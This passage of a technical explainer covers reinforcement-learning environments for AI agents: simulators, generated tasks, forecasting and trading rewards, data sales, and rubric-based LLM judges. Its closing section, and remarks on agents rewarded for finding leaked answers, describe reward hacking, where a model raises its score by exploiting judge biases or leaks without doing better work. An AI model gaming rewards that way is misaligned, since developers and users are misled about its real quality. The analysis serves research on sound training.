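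An agent then produced 1,000 successful trajectories in the real setting and 1,000 in the simulator, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate each set. In SciWorld, the two copies did equally well, and a copy trained on all 2,000 trajectories did better than either. Simulated trajectories were also competitive in WebShop.

The student was trained by imitation, which demands less accuracy from a simulator than reinforcement learning does. Its examples were fixed in advance, so it could not search for actions that the simulator wrongly rewards. The simulator had also learned from at least 40 real trajectories for every simulated one in the comparison. The result is encouraging for developers who want to add examples to a large archive of real behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether a simulator would help those without one.

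Results on WebShop also show where such simulators fail. When the researchers replayed GPT-4o's simulated actions on the actual shopping site, its success rate was 56 percent of what it achieved by working there directly. Under the simulation lemma, small errors at each step can add up over a long task. Here, though, the main problem was that the simulator had trouble inventing plausible search results, and starting from a single page of real ones raised the 56 percent to nearly 100 percent.

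Simulators trained on GPT-4o's behaviour were also less reliable with weaker agents, which tried things that GPT-4o rarely did. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's replayed success rate was 49 percent of its direct rate. This rose to 81 percent when the simulator was trained on the same number of trajectories from four different agents. The problem is serious for reinforcement learning because it usually starts with a weak agent and keeps changing the agent's behaviour.

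### How generated tasks drift from real ones

Even an accurate application can contain tasks that no real user would set. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives an example from Calendar Gym, an environment that the company Turing built to test scheduling. Agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when tasks named calendars by their exact identifiers, but about 40 percent of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. The agents then had to work out which calendar the user meant, without being able to see everything in other people's calendars.

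Generators tend to produce easier tasks with precise requests because these are simpler to grade. Agent World Model's instructions require each task to be a single sentence containing all the necessary information. In one task, a shopper returning a pressure cooker gives the product's full name, the order period, the reason to select from the menu and the refund method. A real customer might write only that the cooker is broken, and most of the agent's work would then be finding out the rest.

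Lyu and colleagues correct this by removing information. A model writes a detailed request, then shortens it to something such as a complaint that the checkout is failing again. The simulated user knows the missing details, such as a recent software update, but reveals them only if the agent asks. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the detailed requests, with no user to question. It scored an average of 28.7 percent over the three parts of τ²-bench, no better than a model trained without the tool-use tasks. The model trained with the details hidden scored 43.3 percent.

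Over-specified requests also produce more silent groups, because all the rollouts follow the same listed steps. Having fewer silent groups may explain part of the improvement from hiding the details, but hiding them also gave the agent practice in talking to a user, which τ²-bench requires. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which depend less on conversation, hiding the details raised the average only from 39.1 to 42.6 percent.

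The records in generated applications are too tidy as well. Applications in Agent World Model average 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven per table, and GPT-5 creates them specifically to make the tasks possible. An agent looking for a customer's order therefore has few wrong ones to choose from, while real company records contain duplicates, misspellings and unfinished entries. The tasks also assume that the agent has already logged in, so it gets no practice in working out what it is allowed to change, which was one of the difficulties in Calendar Gym.

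Other tasks are impossible. The Qwen models never solved 24 to 28 percent of the Agent World Model tasks during training. Some were probably just hard, while others contained one of the blocking bugs, and the reward is the same in both cases. Generated copies of websites have similar faults, such as buttons that do nothing.

Technical failures can also look like failures by the agent. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project by Sergio Paniego to train a model to paint watercolours by writing code. When the program that displayed the picture timed out or the scorer was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, just like a bad painting. Paniego changed the system to leave those attempts out of the comparison. In Agent World Model, about 4 percent of rollouts run into application errors, and those rollouts still receive a zero. If other attempts in the group succeed, GRPO makes the agent's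 steps in the interrupted rollout less likely, even if they were right.

### Starting from real tool descriptions

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, tries to limit drift by starting with real material. Its developers collected product documents from various industries and descriptions of working tools, many of which use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. An agent then searched the web for data on each subject and organised it into a database, and another agent wrote code for the tools. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

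Many of the tasks are written backwards from a sequence of tool calls. A language model first marks which tools depend on one another. A tool that cancels an order, for example, may need an order number that only a search tool can supply. A program then takes a random walk through these dependencies, favouring the strong ones, so the calls tend to follow a sensible order. It runs the calls and records the results. Finally, a language model writes a request that these calls would satisfy, without naming the tools.

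This guarantees that the task has at least one solution, and the data have some of the variety of the web. But the task may be one that nobody would want done, because a random walk can connect three tools in a way that works technically but serves no purpose. The language model then has to generate a reason for it.

*Agent-World* reports that its agents consistently outperform agents trained in other collections of generated environments, including Agent World Model. But its models first imitated 40,000 trajectories from a ByteDance model, while Wang and colleagues trained the Agent World Model agents only with reinforcement learning. Imitating the ByteDance model may have contributed as much to the better results as using real tool descriptions did.

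### Filters, prices and people

The simplest filter is to run the code. *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it runs and passes more than half of its tests. This removes tools that don't work at all, but a tool that can cancel ordinary orders but not partly shipped ones could still pass this filter. The agent that writes each tool also writes its tests, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both.

Developers also filter tasks by how often an agent solves them. *Agent-World* has an agent try each task five times and keeps the task if at least two attempts succeed. A task that the agent solves half the time has about an 81 percent chance of passing this filter, while one that it solves 10 percent of the time has only about an 8 percent chance. The filter therefore discards many hard but sound tasks along with the impossible ones. *Agent-World* trains on groups of eight rollouts, and a task with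 a 10 percent success rate would still produce both successes and failures in more than half of those groups.

The filter has no upper limit, so it also keeps tasks that the agent always solves. DreamGym instead looks for tasks that the agent solves about half the time and generates new variations of them. But a faulty grader that accepts some wrong answers by chance also produces a mixture of successes and failures, so a success rate in the right range doesn't prove that a task is sound.

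People can catch problems that these filters miss. In blind solving, a person who has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader attempts the task from the same instructions as the agent. If a competent person reaches a different but reasonable result, the request is ambiguous or the grader is too narrow. A person may also notice that the request makes no sense. However, at half an hour each, checking the 10,000 tasks in Agent World Model this way would take 5,000 hours.

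Developers accept weaker checks partly because of cost. Commissioning 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million at the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026. Generating an application with GPT-5 costs less than a dollar, based on Wang and colleagues' figures.

The interviewees, who worked at AI laboratories or companies that build environments, regarded resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality and said that quality was hard to maintain as production grew. Some of them sell carefully built environments and have an interest in promoting this view, but the bugs in Agent World Model are consistent with it.

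## Forecasting agents rewarded by real events

A forecasting agent researches a question about the future, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and answers with a probability. The forecast is then scored against what happens. In a generated application, by contrast, somebody has to write a test of whether the agent succeeded, and that test is often faulty. The reward for a forecast is real and verifiable, but it comes late, and a good forecast can still score badly because something unlikely happened.

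### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the agent gives probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. An agent that always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

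If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the agent does best by setting *p* equal to *q*. A score is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result. Many natural rewards lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, an agent that assigned an event a 70 percent probability would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70 percent and 0.30 if it reported 100 percent.

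The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, but its penalties have no limit. A forecast of 0.1 percent for an event that happens receives a penalty of 6.9, while a Brier score can't exceed 1. Mantic, a forecasting company, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* that training was more stable with the Brier score.

### How many events a small improvement takes

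For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.22. The first forecast scores better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, so its advantage averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.092 ÷ √*n*, so the expected advantage of 0.01 is twice the standard error at roughly 340 questions.

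Real questions are often related. One decision by a central bank can settle questions about interest rates, exchange rates and house prices. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have correlation ρ, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, about 1,000 questions are needed. A weak correlation across all the questions is worse. If it is just 0.01 for every pair, the standard error never falls below 0.009, so no number of questions is enough.

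Extra rollouts can average out a grader's separate random errors, but not the chance in a forecasting question's outcome, because all the rollouts on that question are scored against the same outcome. If an event with a 70 percent chance doesn't happen, GRPO favours forecasts of 0.6 over forecasts of 0.7, whether the group has 16 rollouts or 1,000.

### Training on prediction-market questions

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 percent. Each settled contract provides a question, an outcome and the crowd's forecast for comparison.

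Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the negative Brier score as the reward. For each question they chose a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question once, in order of time, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. They later added about 100,000 questions generated by Lightning Rod Labs, the training-data vendor where several of them work. These are the results on 1,265 later questions:

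| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The calibration error of 0.062 means that the stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 6 percentage points on average. Training on the 10,000 market questions alone had already produced a Brier score of 0.199. The further gain may come as much from combining seven forecasts as from the generated questions.

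Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. The model put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 100 percent. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9 percent.

Dividing the score differences within a group by their standard deviation removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake. Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster around 0.7. Their scores differ more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division makes these differences equal, so training raises the forecast after a yes as much as it lowers it after a no. Yes is the more common outcome, so the forecast keeps rising.

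Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a general formula for this distortion. For a yes-or-no question on which the rollouts differ only slightly, it implies that training pulls the forecast towards

*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

When *q* is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 is pulled towards 0.84, and a forecast of 0.84 towards 0.92. In the experiments, keeping the division worsened the model's probabilities but hardly changed how often its top answer was right, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

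In Turtel's experiment, removing the division led the model to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, so the team added penalties for both.

Another way to reduce the noise is to reward closeness to the market price instead of the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available estimate of the true probabilities. If the price is 70 cents, a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.01 worse than a forecast of 0.7, whatever the outcome. But any mistake in the price becomes a bias in the reward, and the agent can't learn to do better than the market.

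### Real outcomes with generated questions

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions, mostly with yes-or-no answers that a model can get right by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. One question was about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model rejected 60 percent of the questions, most often because the article didn't settle the answer, and kept the best one from each article. More than 40 percent of those still contained the answer, so the researchers had them rewritten or removed. About 52,000 questions passed all the filters. Training on questions that contained the answer made the model worse at forecasting.

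The model gives an answer and a probability *c* that it is right, and another language model decides whether the answer matches the reference. The reward is

- 1 + 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer
- −*c*² for a wrong one

The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus a version of the Brier score, which depends on the model's stated confidence, *c*. With the Brier part alone, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, stated with 10 percent confidence, earns 0.01 on average. That is only slightly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the model did about 40 percent of the time. Adding the accuracy term raises the guess's average reward to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. The accuracy term doesn't depend on *c*, so the model still has no reason to misstate its confidence. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model badly overconfident.

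On 302 later questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, although some larger models answered more questions correctly. Its calibration also improved on general-knowledge and science questions, which is evidence that the training helps beyond forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that nobody has tested the model with real money or in expert tournaments.

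A question written after the event can give away part of the answer. For example, "Who will be confirmed by 17 July?" implies that somebody was confirmed. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating 5,120 training questions using only news from before the forecast date. The team then used a language model to determine the outcomes from later news, and discarded unclear cases. The events are real, but language models write the questions and interpret the outcomes, so the reward is only as reliable as their reading of the news. Discarding unclear cases may also leave events with clearer outcomes than usual.

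Training on these questions with the log score lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The starting score was barely better than always forecasting 50 percent, so some of the gain may come from learning that most proposed events don't happen. In one Metaculus tournament that Mantic examined, 18.8 percent of questions resolved yes. If that rate held, always forecasting 18.8 percent would score 0.153.

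Mantic trained the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on about 10,000 generated questions. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. It gained about 7 points when given forecasting tools and research prepared by Mantic's agents, but only 3 without them. These are the company's own figures.

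### Waiting for events or replaying them

Delay is a separate cost from noise. A developer can reduce noise by asking about more events, but the answers won't come any sooner.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trained three small models to forecast events that had not happened yet, so no answers could leak. Each evening the models forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The system stored the rollouts and added the rewards a day later. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over eight days.

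On average, however, the system could not retrieve an answer in time for 35.65 percent of the questions, and it discarded them. This wastes rollouts and may bias the sample, because questions about postponed or cancelled events are more likely to be discarded.

The next-day deadline also rules out most questions about policy or elections. Another forecasting agent, described below, was trained in 33 updates on questions about events up to 90 days ahead. If each update had to wait 90 days for outcomes, training would take about eight years. The developers could start new forecasts before the old ones resolved, but the rewards would then be for forecasts made by an older version of the model. Cursor largely avoids this problem because its users react within about an hour.

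Replaying past events lets an agent receive its reward immediately instead of waiting for the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 settled Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. The agent makes its forecast as if on a past date and can search only articles dated up to then. Search improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested, but none matched the market. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for market prices. These scores add up the errors for every possible answer, so they can reach 2 and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

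### Agents that do their own research

In the earlier experiments on resolved questions, the model received its evidence ready-made. The AlphaBet agent learns to search as well. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 Forecast-Dojo events. It forecast most of them on several dates, which produced 3,965 tasks. They tested it on 230 later events:

| Model and training | Brier score | Top answer correct |
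|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Chandak's method | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no forecasting training | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Forecasts made on different dates for the same event share an outcome, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by event rather than by forecast. The 95 percent interval for the best AlphaBet score runs from 0.574 to 0.677. Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days, but the agent still did worse than the market.

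To find out what the agent had learned, Ye and colleagues gave other models the articles it found before and after training. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained version of the agent scored about 0.06 better than the untrained version when both read the same articles, and 0.035 better when neither had any. Most of the improvement therefore came from assigning better probabilities, and a good part of that didn't depend on the articles.

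Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also included search in training, using 2,113 Polymarket questions and a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. They report that it beat every frontier model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, by then an older model. On 265 questions, the Qwen model scored 0.254 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 10 percentage points, the standard error of this 0.002 difference would be about 0.006, three times the difference. Both scores are also slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. The team had made the test harder by leaving out questions on which the market was nearly certain, but the market still scored 0.189.

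The drop in calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128, is a more convincing result. Even this measure is rough with so few questions, because a perfectly calibrated agent would show an error of around 0.07 by chance when its forecasts are sorted into ten bins. The team hid market prices from the agent because models that could see the prices mostly copied them.

### How answers leak into the past

A replayed event tests forecasting only if the agent can't find out what happened. One way the outcome can leak is through the model's training data, so developers choose events that happened after that data ends. These questions become unsuitable for newer models, whose training data may include the outcomes.

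Even partial memory of an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate that if memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the true outcome, the Brier score falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)², so moving halfway removes 75 percent of the error. A common check for memory compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. They show that this check can't separate memory from ordinary knowledge, which is also better for recent periods. When tested on questions whose answers they could not have seen, four of five leading models still showed the pattern usually taken as a sign of memory.

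Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are filtered by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to search for pages published before each of 393 questions opened. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer. A page about missile launches, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a list of related stories that mentioned a December 2023 missile test.

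On 93 questions with such leaks, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with strong leaks. A language model classified the pages, and its ratings were identical to people's 76 percent of the time, so the percentages based on them are approximate.

The order of search results can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022. The top results include articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with that conflict only in 2023.

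As with leaked bug fixes, training would reward an agent for finding these pages, a habit that is useless for predicting events that haven't happened yet. A frozen archive such as Forecast-Dojo's is safer than a live search engine if its dates are correct.

Afifi and colleagues searched the live web and filtered the results by site, by date and with a language model. Strict filtering can leave an agent with too little evidence. In one published rollout, the agent had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected pages the agent tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024. Training cut searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, which Afifi and colleagues describe as learned discipline. The agent may also have learned that searching rarely helps in this environment, a habit that would hurt it in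 real use.

Choosing only settled questions can also reveal the answer. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and was settled in 2026, the answer is almost certainly yes. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing dates had passed.

### Financial markets as training environments

Trading agents can be rewarded for the money they make instead of being scored on their probabilities. E.env, a start-up that builds environments from real market data, argues that fixed tasks soon become too easy but markets never do. Trading on a successful strategy makes prices more accurate, which reduces the strategy's advantage. The company's website gives no training results.

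The argument is reasonable for live markets, where other traders adapt. But in a replay of recorded prices, nobody responds to the agent, and it can practise on the same history until it memorises the prices. A task can also stay difficult because it offers little to learn.

Luck is a serious problem for this reward. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model differing only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It would take 16 years for that average to reach twice its standard error, and the market would probably have changed by then. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found in a 50-day live test that success in one market didn't carry over to others.

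Profit also depends on how much risk an agent takes. In a rising market, an agent can make money by holding more shares. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) separated such effects from skill at choosing stocks and found that skill's contribution was near zero for one model and negative for the rest. Wang's agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but earned as much without the headlines. These studies show that profit alone is a poor measure of what an agent has learned, but they don't refute E.env's argument, because they tested language models as traders rather than training them in a market.

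Simulated trades also need assumptions about costs. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) starts each agent with $100,000 and charges 0.1 percent per trade to cover fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the trade's effect on price. This is a sensible estimate for small trades in large companies, but a large buy order raises the price the buyer pays. An agent trained with a flat charge could therefore learn to place orders that would lose money in a real market. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that studies of trading agents rarely report whether their rankings hold under different assumptions about how trades are carried out.

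Turtel's 2025 study included a betting simulation. The trained model bought one share on each of the 1,265 questions, at the market price plus one cent, and made a profit of $52 on a total cost of $433, while o1 made $39. If the questions were independent, the standard deviation from luck would be about $14, so the trained model's profit is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the untrained model also made a profit, even though its forecasts were much less accurate than the market's. Some of the quoted prices may have been out of date, since the team excluded only questions with no trading. A single share hardly moves a price, so the simulation can't show how much an agent could bet before its own orders moved prices enough to remove its advantage.

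## Professional work graded by rubrics, LLM judges and experts

Events eventually show whether a forecast was right, but nothing comparable shows whether a report was good. A longer report covers more but takes longer to read. Medical advice that sends every worried patient to hospital will miss few emergencies but cause many unnecessary trips. Brown (2026), who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* that such tasks often have no clear best answer, and that it is easier to see afterwards what an agent did badly than to write down the goal beforehand.

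Rewards for professional work usually come from an LLM judge or a person, often guided by a rubric. Some of the tasks come from old work records, which companies have begun to buy and sell.

### The market for old work

Some real tasks come from the people who do the work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) has 1,320 tasks, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on work they had done. Some buyers also want the materials professionals produce as they work. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist describes an approach from a "data procurement worker". Reporting notes can identify people who spoke in confidence.

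Companies hold far more material than any individual. Brokers have offered companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their documents, emails, Slack messages and support tickets, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). Failed companies have less reason to refuse. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*, an extract from a Forbes report, says that the captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of messages and task records for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" when it closed. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, arranged the sale and has since opened a marketplace for such archives. It has handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

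Gizmodo describes how developers use company data to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where agents practise office tasks. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报, shows why such records are useful with an example. An employee reports in a support ticket that they can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email gives the solution, and GitHub records the change to the code. A developer could give an agent the ticket and hide everything that came later. Brown recommends working backwards like this, because the developer then knows that the task has a solution.

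The method suits the login problem because the employee either can or can't log in afterwards. An old sales report is harder to grade because the archive shows what somebody sent but seldom whether it was good. Its readers may have ignored it. The archive supplies a realistic task and one example answer, but the developer still needs a grader.

Ali Ansari of micro1 says that AI companies need real-world noise to test their models accurately. This is plausible, but his company sells a simulated business for agents to practise in, and MIT Technology Review noted that no company has published tests comparing training on real-world records with the alternatives. The prices are evidence only that buyers expect the records to help.

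### What de-identification removes

The best-documented sale is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the auction with a bid of $10 million, ahead of $7.5 million from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Early reports put the archive at 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a court filing in November raised the estimate for emails to about 1.9 billion.

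The flight attendants' union objected that the employees' data was much more confidential than the customers' but had much less protection, as quoted in Hong (2026), *‘Adding insult to injury’*. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but no US federal law bans such sales. The money from these sales usually goes to senior creditors and investors. Europe is stricter, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that a failed company there can't sell data it never had a right to sell.

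Google said it would receive no personal information, because another firm would first de-identify the records by removing or changing whatever connects them to a person, such as a name or an email address. Under the sale agreement, Google would choose or approve this firm, pay it and comment on its work (Constantin, 2026, *Spirit Airlines data*). The agreement also required the process to preserve "referential integrity", which means that records belonging together still match afterwards. If Maria Lopez becomes Employee 4417 in one email, she has to be Employee 4417 in every other email, calendar and timecard. Without these links, the login problem above would become four unrelated messages, and an agent could learn little from them.

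The same links help anyone trying to identify Employee 4417. Suppose the messages show that she worked from a base with 300 flight attendants, that she was one of 30 there who took leave in March, and that she was one of two in that group who complained about a certain schedule. A former colleague could probably tell which of the two she was. Members of Congress warned in a letter published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026) that messages, crew base and employment history could together identify somebody even after names had been removed.

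Google then accepted stricter terms. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the sale now excludes health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, will review the de-identified data, and Google has promised not to try to re-identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy start-up, argues that the risk of re-identification remains because each copy or breach is another chance to connect the records.

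These exclusions protect employees but also remove some of the hardest decisions in office work. An agent trained on the remaining data would have few examples of a manager dealing with an illness or a disciplinary dispute.

### From a rubric to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues turn a list of weighted criteria into a number:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

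Here *c* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight. In the simplest version, an LLM judge decides whether the work meets each criterion, so every *c* is 1 or 0. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion that a program can check.

Take two drafts of a report. Draft A is accurate and short but leaves things out, while draft B is complete but longer and less accurate:

| Draft | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Reward with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
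|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The judge gave the same scores both times, but changing the weights changed which draft ranked higher. If brevity stays at 0.2, draft A scores higher whenever accuracy is weighted above about 0.49. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how to trade accuracy against completeness, perhaps without realising how close the decision was.

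Standard GRPO can exaggerate a small gap in reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the group contained only these two drafts, scored with the first set of weights, training would push the model towards short, incomplete reports as strongly as if draft A had scored far higher.

A weighted average also lets good qualities offset a dangerous one. Medical advice that meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria earns 0.9, even if the one it fails is that the dose must be safe. One remedy is to make some criteria absolute, as Lyu and colleagues do with forbidden actions. Another is to subtract points for harmful content. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, does this with criteria worth from −10 to +10 points.

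For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Most developers can't afford that, so they have a language model write the rubric, preferably with an expert's answer as a guide. Brown suggests having several judges look for mistakes in finished rollouts. A mistake they agree on can become a criterion for grading later work more cheaply.

Splitting a judgment into parts reduces random error. Suppose a judge gets each yes-or-no verdict wrong 10 percent of the time. The standard deviation of the error is 0.3 for a single overall verdict, but 0.3 ÷ √10, or about 0.095, for the average of ten separate verdicts. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If the judge favors confident writing, that bias may inflate all ten verdicts, and averaging will not remove it.

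### Rubrics against other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses against them. They compared this with having the judge rate each response from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

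The second figure is the fairer test, because HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics. Most of the rubrics' lead disappeared when the judge giving a single rating also had the reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and less from dividing the score into parts. A rubric is still useful when a question has several good answers, since a reference answer shows only one of them.

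In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with alternatives including reward models, which predict the answers that people would prefer. They used a checklist for each instruction to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to favour it. Only the checklist method improved results on all five benchmarks. It gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, a task well suited to checklists. It gained 3 points on the more general Arena-Hard.

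A fixed rubric may stop being useful once the agent meets most of its criteria. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the rubric during training. The agent searches the web and writes long research reports, while another model compares the agent's latest attempts and adds criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. On four benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter agent matched or beat commercial research agents that cost far more to run. LLM judges also did most of the scoring on those benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence of whether readers would prefer the agent's reports.

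Rubrics can also supplement fixed checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used verifiable rewards for questions with exact answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results from the combination than from either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can deduct points for false reasoning that reaches the right answer, which a check of the answer alone would accept.

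### Optimising too hard against a judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the score, and a higher score earns the same reward whether it comes from better work or from bias in the judge. The easy improvements in quality tend to run out first, and after that the easiest way to raise the score may be to write whatever the judge overrates.

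Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones and scored the results with the large one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

true score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

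where *d* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where ln *d* equals α/β − 1. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score rises to about 1.36 when *d* is 2.7, and falls back to zero when *d* is 7.4. By then the model is no better than before training, though the reward it was trained on may still be rising. Larger reward models, trained on more data, delayed the fall.

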